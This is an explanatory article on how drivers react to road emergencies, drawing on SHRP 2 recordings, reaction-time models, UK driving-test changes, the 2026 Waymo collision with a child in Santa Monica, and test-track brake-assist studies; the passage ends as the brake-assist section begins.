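# How drivers respond to emergencies, why they rarely practise them, and what automation changes

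## What an emergency asks of a driver, and how seldom it comes

An emergency response is what a driver does in the last seconds before a likely crash, usually braking, steering or both. Road-safety researchers study it with cameras in ordinary cars, with staged surprises on test tracks and in simulators, and by reconstructing real crashes. The subject matters more now that some cars steer and brake for themselves, because these cars can hand control back to the driver at short notice, sometimes just when an emergency response is needed. Most adults in rich countries drive, many of them daily, but few have had much practice at responding to emergencies.

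### The steps of a response

Suppose a van stops abruptly. The driver behind must be looking at the road to see it. She has to judge how fast the gap is closing and whether the van is stopping or only slowing, and its brake lights look the same either way. She has to choose whether to brake, steer round the van or do both, and steering helps only if there is free space beside it. Then she must move her right foot from the accelerator to the brake and press it, turn the wheel, or both. After that, she must keep the pedal down hard until the car stops or, if she has swerved, steer back without losing grip.

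A driver can go wrong at any of these points. A driver looking at a phone sees the van late. One who hits the accelerator by mistake may have seen, judged and chosen correctly, but moved the foot to the wrong pedal. Another brakes promptly but at half strength. Researchers often measure brake reaction time, the time from the appearance of a hazard to the driver's first press on the brake. This measure combines the time taken to see, judge, choose and move, and it leaves out how hard the driver then brakes.

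Recordings of real drivers give some idea of what people choose. The largest set comes from the naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which recorded ordinary drivers on everyday trips. It followed about 3,400 drivers from six US sites between 2010 and 2013, with four camera views, radar and accelerometers in each car (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016, *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*). *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) examines the study's near-crashes, events in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash. Drivers braked in 73 per cent of them and combined braking with steering in another 23 per cent, which leaves very little for steering alone. The true share of steering is probably somewhat higher, because software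 searched the recordings for violent movements of the car, and Hankey and colleagues report that the search for sudden deceleration turned up 3,950 near-crashes while the search for sideways acceleration turned up 71.

### Reflexes and learned actions

Braking is not a reflex in the strict sense, even though people say that they braked "by reflex". A true reflex needs no learning and no decision. The reflex that a road emergency is most likely to set off is the startle response, a blink and a contraction of muscles in the neck, shoulders, upper back, arms and legs. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, its main trigger is sudden onset, and laboratories typically use sounds that reach full loudness in under 10 milliseconds. The response is very fast. *Comparison of the reticulospinal drive to lumbar erector spinae muscles* reports that a sound of 116 decibels produced activity in a neck muscle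 after 72 milliseconds on average and in the lower back after 105. But the neck muscle responded to fewer than half of the sounds, so the response is less dependable than its reputation suggests.

The blink and the flinch do not slow a car. The blink shuts the eyes for a moment, and *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment* describes the flinch as a defensive reaction that interrupts whatever the person was doing. A burst tyre or a horn may well startle a driver, but a stationary queue ahead probably will not, because it grows in the driver's view over several seconds.

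Startle can speed up a useful movement in the special case where a person knows which movement to make and has already prepared it. In *Response triggering by an acoustic stimulus increases with stimulus intensity* (Maslovat, Sadler and colleagues, 2021), participants prepared a response and waited for a visual signal to make it. A loud sound before the signal could trigger the response involuntarily, and louder sounds did so more often. *A broadband acoustic stimulus is more likely than a pure tone* notes that in some experiments of this type the muscles became active within 65 milliseconds, which some researchers consider too fast for the normal route through the brain's cortex. But a driver on the way home from work has not prepared to brake at full force.

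Full braking is a learned action, even if it feels automatic. It therefore depends on what the driver has done before, and nearly all braking in ordinary driving is gentle.

### Stopping distance

A stopping car covers some distance before the brakes act and some more while they act. The sum is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The braking part follows from simple mechanics: a car that slows steadily from speed v needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed on the way.

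In this example, a car is travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to reach the brake. The 1.5 seconds is a round figure for illustration; measured times vary a great deal. The car then decelerates at 0.7 g (6.87 metres per second squared), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This rate is realistic, since peak deceleration averaged between 0.69 and 0.76 g, depending on the age group, in the rear-end near-crashes that Seacrist and colleagues analysed.

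- Before braking: 20.1 × 1.5 = 30.2 metres
- While braking: 20.1² / (2 × 6.87) = 29.4 metres
- Total: 59.6 metres, or about 195 feet

A real stop would take a little longer, since 0.7 g is a peak and a car needs a moment to reach it. Even so, the car covers half of the stopping distance before it begins to slow.

If an obstacle stood exactly where this driver comes to rest, someone who braked equally hard but half a second later would hit it at about 26 mph. Someone who reacted on time but braked at only 0.4 g would hit it at about 29 mph. Weak braking can raise the impact speed as much as a slow reaction does, though reaction time gets most of the attention.

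### How often emergencies happen

Estimates of how often a driver needs any of this range from every few months to once every 50 years, mostly because people count different things.

In an early analysis of SHRP 2, experienced adults aged 35 to 54 had 40.0 critical events (crashes and near-crashes) per million miles, or one every 25,000 miles. US drivers averaged 31.1 miles a day in 2024, or about 11,350 a year, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025). At that rate, a driver would take 2.2 years to cover 25,000 miles.

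A later count produced a higher rate. Finding emergencies in over a million hours of recordings takes a lot of labour, because software flags suspicious stretches but trained reviewers must then watch the video. The reviewers started with the most violent events and gave priority to crashes, and Hankey and colleagues warned in 2016 that many near-crashes remained undetected. A database update in August 2017 added more than 3,000 events involving young and adult drivers. When Seacrist and colleagues counted again, the rate for the same age group was 107.1 per million miles, or one in about 9,300 miles, which is one every ten months. The driving itself had not changed, and the older rate was lower partly because the search was incomplete, so the newer rate is the better guide.

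Seacrist and colleagues kept only events in which the recorded driver had made an obvious error. They excluded those in which another driver erred or a deer ran out, as well as trivial encounters with kerbs, traffic cones and small animals. Of 4,818 near-crashes across four age groups, 2,916 remained. These exclusions are sensible for research on driver error, but they undercount the emergencies that give drivers practice, because a driver has to brake just as hard for somebody else's mistake.

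The raw totals, by contrast, overstate how often emergencies occur. *SynSHRP2* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,874 crashes and 6,924 near-crashes from the study, and *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) gives the mileage as 34.5 million. That is 255 events per million miles, or one every four months. But SHRP 2 counts as a "crash" any contact that measurably transfers energy and any unplanned departure from the road, even by one tyre. Of the 1,549 crashes in the 2016 release, 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn, and only 271 looked serious enough to report to the police. Drivers under 25 also drove about a third of the miles, and they have far more critical events per mile than older drivers.

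US national statistics, by contrast, count only crashes reported to the police, so they leave out near-crashes and unreported bumps. *Quick Facts 2024*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 6,180,241 such crashes in 2024 over 3.294 trillion vehicle miles. That is 1.9 per million miles, or one every 533,000 miles or so. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) records that nearly three quarters of them damaged only property. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but involves two drivers, so drivers average fewer than 533,000 miles between reported crashes.

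| What the count includes | Events per million miles | Miles per event | Time at 11,350 miles a year | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes, later database | 255 | 3,900 | 4 months | Shi and colleagues |
| All SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes, 2016 release | 123 | 8,100 | 9 months | Hankey and colleagues |
| At-fault crashes and near-crashes, ages 35–54 | 107.1 | 9,300 | 10 months | Seacrist and colleagues |
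| Crashes and near-crashes, ages 35–54, before the 2017 update | 40.0 | 25,000 | 2.2 years | Early SHRP 2 analysis |
| SHRP 2 crashes serious enough to report, 2016 release | 7.9 | 127,000 | 11 years | Hankey and colleagues |
| US police-reported crashes, all vehicles, 2024 | 1.9 | 533,000 | 47 years | NHTSA |

For an experienced driver, my reading of these numbers would be too precise if it went beyond "perhaps once or twice a year".

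Each emergency lasts a few seconds, while a driver spends about 370 hours a year at the wheel. In some near-crashes, the other party, not the driver, swerves or brakes.

Milder events are much more common. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, used data from Google's in-car software to count hard braking in California and Virginia. On local and arterial roads they found 0.02 to 0.03 events per mile, or one every 33 to 50 miles, a distance the average driver covers in a day or two. They do not give the deceleration that counted as hard, so it is difficult to know how close these events come to an emergency. Still, ordinary driving clearly offers plenty of practice at noticing trouble and braking firmly, but very little at braking as hard as the car can.

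### Why drivers do not rehearse

People could practise for rare driving emergencies, as they do for fires, but an emergency stop on a public road risks a collision from behind, so safe practice needs an empty road or a track. A driver practising alone also knows when the stop is coming, and so doesn't have to notice a hazard, judge it and choose what to do, which take up much of a real response. Professional courses solve some of these problems but can create others. Some skid-control courses, for example, were followed by more crashes.

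Ordinary drivers in Britain and the United States also have no general legal duty to train again once they have passed the test. There is a reasonable case against blanket re-testing, at least for knowledge of the rules. AA New Zealand's *What happens to driver knowledge over time* (2026) found little evidence that drivers' knowledge declines overall with the years since licensing, and recommended help for particular groups instead. The gaps it did find concerned newer rules, less common traffic control devices and complex or changing situations, and seemed to depend more on exposure than on the passing of time. Physical skills may differ from knowledge of the rules, but if they also depend on exposure, drivers are unlikely to stay good at emergency braking, because they seldom do it.

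The emergency stop has become less common in Great Britain's driving test. Until 2025, examiners asked for it in one of every three tests. In May of that year, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) began a trial at 20 test centres that cut this to one in seven, and DVSA's *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025) announced that the change would be permanent from 24 November. The current guidance for examiners, *Car driving test*, gives the same figure. Northern Ireland runs its own test, and nidirect's *About the practical test for cars* still tells candidates to expect an emergency stop.

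DVSA's *Trialling changes to the driving test* gives a serious reason for the change. Examiners need slow roads for the exercise, and the detour limits the time a candidate can spend on faster ones, including the rural roads where 48 per cent of the deaths and serious injuries in young drivers' collisions occur. DVSA also pointed out that the old frequency dated from 1999, before anti-lock brakes (ABS) became mandatory on new cars in 2004. ABS stops the wheels from locking, so the driver can brake fully and still steer, without having to ease off the pedal to end a skid, but the driver must still press hard enough. The syllabus still requires learners to study the emergency stop, but most can now expect to pass without showing an examiner that they can do it. When it announced the result of the trial, DVSA cited favourable comments from examiners but gave no measurements of how well new drivers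 brake.

### When the car does the driving

Automation changes how much of this work falls to the driver. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away, but the car may signal her to take back control. This signal is called a takeover request, and a takeover is any switch of control from the automation to the driver, whether the car or the driver starts it. When a takeover begins, a Level 2 driver should already have seen the hazard, though her hands and feet may have been idle for an hour. A Level 3 driver may have seen nothing and have to start by finding the hazard. *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task* summarises earlier experiments, which found that people take longer to resume control when they have not been monitoring the drive, and that they accept more distracting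 tasks while the car drives itself.

All this raises two questions: does practice improve emergency responses, and does automation remove practice that matters?

In the SHRP 2 data, Seacrist and colleagues counted about eight near-crashes for every crash among teenagers and about 25 among adults aged 35 to 54, so the older group avoided a crash in a larger share of its critical events. Experience may well have helped. But drivers over 70, who had been driving longest, had only about three near-crashes per crash. Ageing is an obvious explanation, and it means that years of driving cannot simply be used as a measure of skill in an emergency.

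Automation takes away little emergency practice, because drivers get little to begin with. Someone who needs an emergency manoeuvre once or twice a year, and who hands half of her miles to the car, loses at most about one such occasion a year. She loses far more everyday practice at watching traffic, judging closing speeds and braking firmly. Whether she becomes worse at taking back control depends on how much an emergency response draws on that everyday practice.

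## Crashes recorded in everyday traffic: how fast drivers react

In a 2000 review of brake reaction times, Green reported that drivers take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to reach the brake when they know exactly what is coming, 1.25 seconds when they respond to a common signal such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds when they are surprised, for example by an object that suddenly enters the car's path. Summala objected the same year that these figures neglect urgency, citing evidence that drivers can brake for something unexpected in about a second if the collision is near enough.

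Researchers disagree about whether reaction time is mainly a property of the driver or depends on how the situation develops. A figure measured in one experiment would apply to any crash if the first view is right, but may be wrong for the next crash if the second is. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) review this dispute in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* and then test both views on recordings of real emergencies.

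### The recordings

Markkula and colleagues collected records of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a driver ran into the vehicle ahead or almost did. SHRP 2 supplied 46 of the crashes and 211 of the near-crashes, which were all the rear-end events in its database in spring 2014. The other 100 events came from commercial fleets whose vehicles carried Lytx recorders. These events involved cars, heavy trucks and buses, and 77 happened in the United States and 23 in four African countries.

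The researchers then removed 34 events. In 11, the driver was still looking away at the moment of impact or, in a near-crash, when the time to collision was shortest. In 13, the driver had last stopped watching the road because their eyes closed, possibly from drowsiness. In one, the recorded vehicle was in front, and nine had faulty data. That left 99 crashes and 224 near-crashes. The exclusions make sense for a study of reaction timing, since a driver who never looks up has no reaction to measure, but they make drivers as a group look more responsive than they are.

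The driver braked, with or without steering, in 309 of the remaining 323 events (96 per cent), only steered in four, and did neither in ten. All ten ended in a crash, so about one crash in ten involved no evasive action, even among drivers who had looked at the road beforehand. Earlier researchers had thought, based on police reports, that doing nothing was fairly common. Markkula and colleagues suspect that many of the drivers in those reports who seemed to do nothing were looking away until the impact, and that others braked too late or too lightly to leave any evidence.

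To find the moment at which braking began, the researchers fitted a simple shape to the acceleration record of each vehicle. The shape has three straight pieces and four unknowns:

- a level stretch at the initial acceleration, a₀
- a moment, t_B, at which the driver starts to brake
- a slope, j_B, along which the deceleration builds up
- a second level stretch at the final deceleration, a₁

A computer tried every combination of the four values on a fine grid and kept the one with the smallest squared error. The shape accounted for at least 70 per cent of the variation in 282 of the 301 events that had enough data. This method detects when the vehicle slows, which is slightly after the driver's foot touches the pedal, so it tends to overestimate reaction times a little.

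### Looming and inverse tau

The researchers also needed a measure of urgency that a driver could actually see. They used looming, the growth of the vehicle ahead in the driver's view. If the vehicle's image takes up an angle θ and that angle grows at a rate θ̇, then

inverse tau = θ̇ / θ

In principle, a driver can judge how soon a collision would happen from the fraction by which the image of the vehicle ahead grows each second, without knowing the vehicle's size, distance or speed. A vehicle of width w at a distance d, with a closing speed v, spans an angle of about w/d in the driver's view, and this angle grows at a rate of about wv/d². Dividing the growth rate by the angle cancels the width and leaves v/d, which is 1 divided by the time to collision.

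As an example, take a driver who is closing at 10 metres per second (22 mph) on a car 1.8 metres wide.

| Distance | Angle | Growth of the angle | Inverse tau | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.018 radians | 0.0018 radians per second | 0.1 per second | 10 s |
| 50 m | 0.036 radians | 0.0072 radians per second | 0.2 per second | 5 s |

Halving the distance doubles inverse tau and quadruples the speed at which the image grows. According to laboratory work that Markkula and colleagues cite, people who are waiting for an object to loom notice its image growing at about 0.003 radians per second. So at 100 metres, the driver in this example probably sees a car but can't tell that it is getting closer.

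### When drivers began to brake

Drivers tended to start braking when inverse tau, a measure of looming, was around 0.2 per second. In 221 (84 per cent) of the 264 events that Markkula and colleagues could time against this threshold, the driver began to brake within one second after first seeing looming that strong. This pattern varied with where the driver had been looking.

| Start of braking | Driver looked back when looming was already past the threshold (142 events) | Driver was watching as looming reached the threshold (122 events) |
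|---|---|---|
| Before the threshold | None | 20 (16%) |
| Within one second after it | 141 (99%) | 80 (66%) |
| More than one second after it | 1 (1%) | 22 (18%) |

Drivers who looked up to find a vehicle already looming braked after 0.42 seconds on average, and faster when the situation was more urgent. This is faster than Green's figure for people who know exactly what is coming. The true average may be slightly longer, because the fleet recorders took only four readings a second. Markkula and colleagues also suggest that some drivers noticed the looming in their peripheral vision and began to move their foot before their eyes had returned to the road. Even so, nearly all of these ordinary drivers braked within a second in emergencies they had not rehearsed.

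Reaction times varied far more among the drivers who had been watching all along. A few braked several seconds after the threshold, which is strange if one assumes that attentive drivers react faster than distracted ones.

Drivers do not seem to have taken much account of their own speed. When the researchers replaced inverse tau with a measure that includes speed, the spread of braking times around the threshold widened from 0.77 to 0.98 seconds. They treat this result as tentative, but it would matter on fast roads. If two drivers approach a stationary queue, one at 30 mph and the other at 70 mph, and both start braking one second after inverse tau reaches 0.2, each would reach the queue in four seconds at their current speed. To stop in time, the slower driver needs a steady deceleration of 0.17 g and the faster one needs 0.40 g.

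Deceleration also built up faster in more urgent situations, when the vehicle ahead was looming more strongly as braking began. Markkula and colleagues think that drivers brake in successive adjustments, each in proportion to how much the looming exceeds what they expected. This works well in ordinary traffic, where one gentle press is usually enough. In an emergency, the driver presses, sees the vehicle ahead still growing and presses again, so full braking may come much later than the first touch of the pedal.

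Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2019) correct the units of the published rates for this build-up in their *Corrigendum to "A farewell to brake reaction times?"*. They had labelled the rates in metres per second cubed, but the values were in g per second, a unit almost ten times as large. A driver whose deceleration grows by 1 g per second reaches 0.7 g in 0.7 seconds, whereas one whose deceleration grows by 1 metre per second cubed would need nearly seven seconds. Only the labels were wrong, and the conclusions do not change.

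A more serious worry is that drivers who braked early would often have avoided a near-crash, and so would never have entered the sample. The threshold of 0.2 may only be the point at which ordinary slow reactions start to be recorded. Markkula and colleagues accept that this selection probably distorts the results somewhat, but they give two reasons why it cannot be the main cause. First, late reactions become rare soon after the threshold, which selection does not explain. Second, the timing pattern from the road accounted for 73 per cent of the differences in average reaction time across the conditions of four simulator studies, in which every participant is counted, however early they brake. The second reason is stronger. The recordings are therefore good evidence of what determines the timing of later reactions, though they remain a poor guide to how often drivers react early.

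### A fast reaction to a late cue

Researchers have often measured reaction time from the moment the brake lights of the vehicle ahead come on. This rarely works for the recorded events. In 59 per cent of the 264 events, the brake lights were on throughout the period in question, and in 7 per cent they never came on. In the remaining 90 events, the lights came on while the driver was watching, but in more than half of them the driver braked over a second later, and occasionally five or six seconds later, which is hard to call a reaction to the lights.

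A calculation shows what may be happening. Two drivers are following other cars at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The first is 20 metres behind a car that brakes hard, at 0.7 g, so inverse tau reaches 0.2 after 0.55 seconds. The second is 40 metres behind a car that brakes at only 0.3 g, so inverse tau takes 2.2 seconds to reach 0.2. If both drivers brake exactly half a second after inverse tau reaches 0.2, they have reacted equally fast, but the second received the cue later. A researcher who started the clock with the brake lights would record reaction times of 1.1 and 2.7 seconds, and might wrongly conclude that the second driver was drowsy or distracted.

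In the simulator studies that Markkula and colleagues re-examined, average reaction times in the same basic scenario ranged from one to three seconds, depending only on how urgent the experimenters made it. On this view, Green's figure of 1.5 seconds mostly measures how long a typical surprise takes to become visibly dangerous.

A fixed threshold describes the average timing fairly well, but it does not explain why attentive drivers vary so much, or why people react faster still when the looming is stronger. For that, Markkula and colleagues turn to evidence accumulation, an idea with wide support in laboratory psychology and neuroscience. The brain keeps a running total, A, of the evidence that braking is necessary, and the foot moves when the total reaches a certain level:

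rate of change of A = looming + other evidence for braking − evidence against braking + noise

The noise is random variation in the activity of nerve cells. When the vehicle ahead is far away, its looming is too weak to add anything to the total, and nobody reacts. As the vehicle gets closer, the looming adds a little, but the noise is of similar size, so some drivers reach the level much earlier than others. Close to the collision, the looming is so strong that the total rises almost at once, regardless of the noise. A driver who looks up only then reacts quickly, while one who has been watching from the start may react at any time while the looming and the noise are of similar size.

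The term for evidence against braking helps explain the very late reactions. Markkula and colleagues looked at the videos of attentive drivers who braked long after the threshold, and often found that something had misled them. In one type of case, a slower vehicle signalled to leave the motorway, which gave the driver behind good reason to think the lane was about to clear, but it then stayed in its lane and stopped. In another, a vehicle had stopped on a slip road while the driver behind was trying to merge. The researchers point out that these cases are anecdotal, but they fit this explanation.

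Evidence accumulation also reconciles Green with Summala, because expectation changes how readily the total rises and urgency changes how fast the evidence comes in. But other mechanisms might produce the same pattern. *Kinematics-dependent brake response in naturalistic rear-end emergencies emerges from cognitive behavior model* describes a simulated driver, driveBOT, that also responds at a looming threshold and does so faster when the situation is urgent. A simulation can show that a mechanism could produce the behaviour, but not that human drivers use it.

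### Starting the clock at the surprise

Looming works as a cue when the danger is straight ahead, but it is less helpful at a junction, where a car on a side road may be in plain view for several seconds before its driver fails to give way. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose a more general rule, which is to count response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. They work at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, which wants a standard of human performance for judging its own cars.

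At the junction, the driver on the main road expects the other car to slow down. Reaction time starts only when that car has come too close to stop comfortably and has not slowed. It also starts when brake lights come on ahead on an open motorway, but not when they come on in front of a red traffic light, because the driver behind expected them and may already be slowing down.

In this framework, surprise can be measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the driver had assigned to what they then see. In base 2, an event with a 1 in 2 chance carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance carries about 10. Surprise can also be measured by how far the evidence shifts the driver's beliefs. Either way, the driver acts once the new belief ("this car is not going to stop") is strong enough, so the framework is a form of evidence accumulation in which surprise is the evidence.

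For practical use, the researchers simplified this into a procedure for analysing video. Two analysts mark the first surprising evidence, T₁, and a later point, T₂, when the danger has become unmistakable. In rear-end cases, the researchers set T₂ at the point when the image of the vehicle ahead is growing at 0.05 radians per second, a value they call somewhat arbitrary. A straight-line formula then predicts the driver's response time from the interval between T₁ and T₂. The faster the evidence builds up, the faster the predicted response.

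Engström and colleagues had good reason to make response time depend on the situation. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments with braking lead vehicles in which average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two vehicles accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. Their own data, from the SHRP 2 recordings, are much more limited and include only 36 events in which a lead vehicle braked. They also left out drivers who never responded. This is reasonable because they wanted a standard of attentive driving, but the formula therefore does not describe the average motorist.

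### Why rare events are hard to react to

If response time depends on expectation, the rarity of emergencies makes drivers slower to respond, and little of that delay comes from moving the foot to the brake. Suppose one driver puts the odds that the car ahead is about to stop dead at 1 to 1,000, while another, who has noticed a queue further on, puts them at 1 to 10. If each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by ten, the second driver reaches even odds after one piece and the first after three. These numbers are invented, but anyone who updates beliefs sensibly will need more evidence for an event they consider less likely.

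The first driver is not being careless, because nearly all the brake lights a driver sees call for a gentle response or none, and braking hard at every one would endanger the traffic behind. Engström and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because a driver with a lower threshold for action responds sooner but overreacts more often.

Drivers would therefore probably gain only a little from practising moving the foot quickly. Those who looked up at a looming vehicle braked in under half a second on average, without special practice. Drivers can gain more by recognising danger before the looming is strong, for example by noticing the queue beyond the car ahead, and by keeping a longer gap. In the hard-braking example above, doubling the gap from 20 to 40 metres delays the cue by half a second but the collision by about a full second.

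Everyday driving can thus help or hinder an emergency response. Drivers learn which signs tend to come before trouble, which lets them react sooner. But they also learn, over thousands of repetitions, to expect the car ahead to keep going. Someone who drove less would lose some of their knowledge of the warning signs, and the recordings don't make clear how much that would worsen their response to an emergency.

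### Waymo's attentive human and the collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

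KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links that model to a post on benchmarking that Waymo published in September 2022. The attentive human is therefore very probably the driver Engström and colleagues describe, who is unimpaired and looking at the conflict. Waymo did not give the modelled driver's response time or braking force in its statement, but a rough calculation can estimate how much later that driver brakes than the car. If both brake at a constant 0.7 g from 17 mph, a human who hits the child at 14 mph started braking about 0.3 seconds after the car did.

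That makes the human only slightly slower than the car. If the car needed about 0.2 seconds to begin braking, the human needed half a second, which is shorter than any of Green's figures. A driver who took 1.5 seconds would have hit the child without braking. On timing alone, Waymo seems to have compared its car with a very good human driver, and the claim that the car did better is believable.

It still rests on a long extrapolation. Engström and colleagues tested their formula on drivers who were following other vehicles, and a child who runs out from between stopped cars gives a driver very different evidence to react to. They argue that the method extends to other conflicts in principle. Their paper also covers only when the driver responds, but impact speed depends on how the driver then brakes or steers as well.

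Critics have mostly questioned the speed of approach rather than the reaction time. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argued that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the confusion of the school drop-off or taking another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, called on Waymo to release the video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

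The facts of the crash partly support this objection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly, hidden by the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier.

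By the same rough calculation, approaching 5 mph slower than Waymo's car would have more than made up for a human's slower reaction. A human who passed the queue at about 12 mph and began to brake 0.3 seconds later than the car did would have stopped just short of the child. A human who passed at 15 mph and braked equally late would have hit her at about 10 mph. These figures assume that the child appears at the same distance and moves in the same way, and they barely change if the car's own response took anywhere from zero to half a second.

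A typical human might not have driven that slowly. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the child more. So the car may well have done better than an average driver but worse than a careful one.

The surprise-based account suggests that these two drivers would also have reacted differently. The simplified method assumes that every driver starts out expecting others to behave normally, regardless of experience. But a parent who has just watched several children climb out of cars would need less evidence to believe that another child was about to run out, and would probably be driving more slowly and be readier to brake. Waymo's comparison takes the 17 mph as given and leaves out this part of human skill.

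The federal inquiry also focuses on the approach speed. In its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (28 January 2026), NHTSA said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given how close it was to a school at drop-off time. The inquiry also covers speed limits and what the car did after the impact. NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and recognise children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply does not include the answers.

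Neither agency has announced a conclusion. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it published its preliminary findings. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November, mentions NHTSA's January investigation but gives no result. It mainly covers a separate inquiry into whether a software update failed to stop 2,895 Waymo vehicles from passing school buses with flashing red lights.

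## Surprise obstacles on a test track: braking too weakly and steering too much

Recordings from everyday traffic show when drivers brake, but not how much harder the same driver could have braked in the same car. Researchers can measure that on a test track, because they can stage the same emergency for every driver and then repeat it.

### An inflatable barricade at 45 mph

Fitch, Blanco and colleagues (2010), in *Human Performance Evaluation of Light Vehicle Brake Assist Systems*, ran such a test for NHTSA on a closed road at Virginia Tech. Sixty-four people, half aged 18 to 25 and half 65 or over, drove a Mercedes-Benz R350 or a Volvo S80 at 45 mph. They spent 25 minutes calling out which lights came on around them and on which side the seat vibrated. They had no reason to think the experiment was about braking, although the consent form mentioned that something unexpected might happen.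 On the first lap, the experimenter exclaimed that the recording wasn't running and asked the driver to stop quickly, so that everyone had tried the brakes before the emergency.

Some minutes later, a nylon barricade inflated across the whole road, about 2.5 seconds ahead of the car. Only 11 of the 64 drivers stopped, and five of those still hit the barricade. The other 53 went through it, either because they reached the brake too late or because they decided to keep going. Deciding to keep going makes some sense when the obstacle is nylon, so the test probably exaggerates how many people would have driven into the back of a lorry.

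The drivers then went round again, knowing that the barricade would inflate but not when. This time 58 of 63 stopped, and only three of those touched it. (The barricade failed to launch on time for one driver.)

Drivers reacted faster when they expected the barricade, but they did not brake harder. The ten drivers who stopped both times took 1.04 seconds to reach the brake when the barricade surprised them and 0.72 seconds when they expected it. After touching the pedal, they needed about 34 metres to stop in both cases. They may not have needed to brake harder when they expected the barricade, because they had started sooner.

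The stopping-distance formula shows how much depended on how hard the driver braked. The barricade needed a moment to inflate, so the car triggered it from about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. A driver who reached the brake after 1.04 seconds had 39 metres left to stop.

- At 0.9 g, the car needs 23 metres and stops with 16 to spare.
- At 0.45 g, the car needs 46 metres and hits the barricade at about 17 mph.

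A driver who brakes at full strength can therefore take almost 1.9 seconds to reach the pedal and still stop in time. At half strength, the limit is 0.7 seconds, and even the drivers who knew what was coming averaged 0.8. The 11 who stopped at the surprise barricade averaged 0.48 g, close to half strength, which explains why nearly half of them hit it. The averages leave out everyone who drove through, so they cover only the best of the group.

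### What the teaching changed

After the second barricade, the experimenter taught each driver to brake hard. The driver first stood outside the parked car and watched the experimenter stamp on the pedal three times, then sat in the passenger seat during a full stop from 45 mph. After a break, the driver practised the movement in the parked car and got feedback if it was too slow. The driver then made three stops from 45 mph at the sound of an alarm, with no barricade.

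| | Surprise barricade | Expected barricade | Alarm, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak force on the pedal | 34 lb | 27 lb | 121 lb |
| Average distance from first touching the pedal to stopping | 34.7 m | 32.9 m | 22.4 m |
| Drivers who triggered brake assist | 0 | 3 | 18 |

The force and distance in the last column cover only the stops hard enough to activate the anti-lock brakes, so they make the teaching look more effective than it was. But these were more than half of the taught stops, and most of the others were nearly as short. One young man took 30 metres to stop at the surprise barricade, 40 when he expected it, and between 21 and 22 in each of his three taught stops.

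Fitch and colleagues' results suggest that lack of strength was rarely why drivers braked weakly, although their paper introduces weak braking as a physical limitation. Many of the people who had pressed the pedal with about 30 pounds of force pressed with 100 or more later in the same session. They had either not known how hard a car can brake or not thought of braking that hard.

The cause of the difference is less clear. Between the barricades and the alarm, the drivers were taught, but they also got used to the car, were no longer surprised and were explicitly asked to stop as fast as possible. The alarm also left them less time than the barricade had, only 1.9 seconds, which gave them more reason to brake hard. No control group made the same number of stops without the teaching.

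A pilot test by the same researchers offers limited evidence because it included four drivers. Each driver twice pressed the brake as fast as possible when an alarm sounded, and none triggered brake assist. The researchers then demonstrated a hard stop and asked the drivers to copy it, and three of the four did. Surprise cannot explain the change, because the drivers knew both before and after the demonstration that they were about to brake hard. Practice might explain it, though two failed attempts seem like little practice.

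The study shows that a short lesson can get drivers to make the right braking movement when asked. Neither test shows whether the lesson lasts, because no driver came back a month later to face another barricade. We therefore don't know whether a driver who has once felt a full stop will brake that way when a van pulls out.

### Brake assist and the driver who presses too softly

Brake assist is designed to compensate for weak braking by adding force when the driver presses the pedal in a way that suggests an emergency. Daimler-Benz and the supplier TRW developed it in the 1990s, after simulator research showed that many drivers, especially inexperienced ones, do not use all the braking their car can provide. It became standard on Mercedes-Benz cars in 1997.

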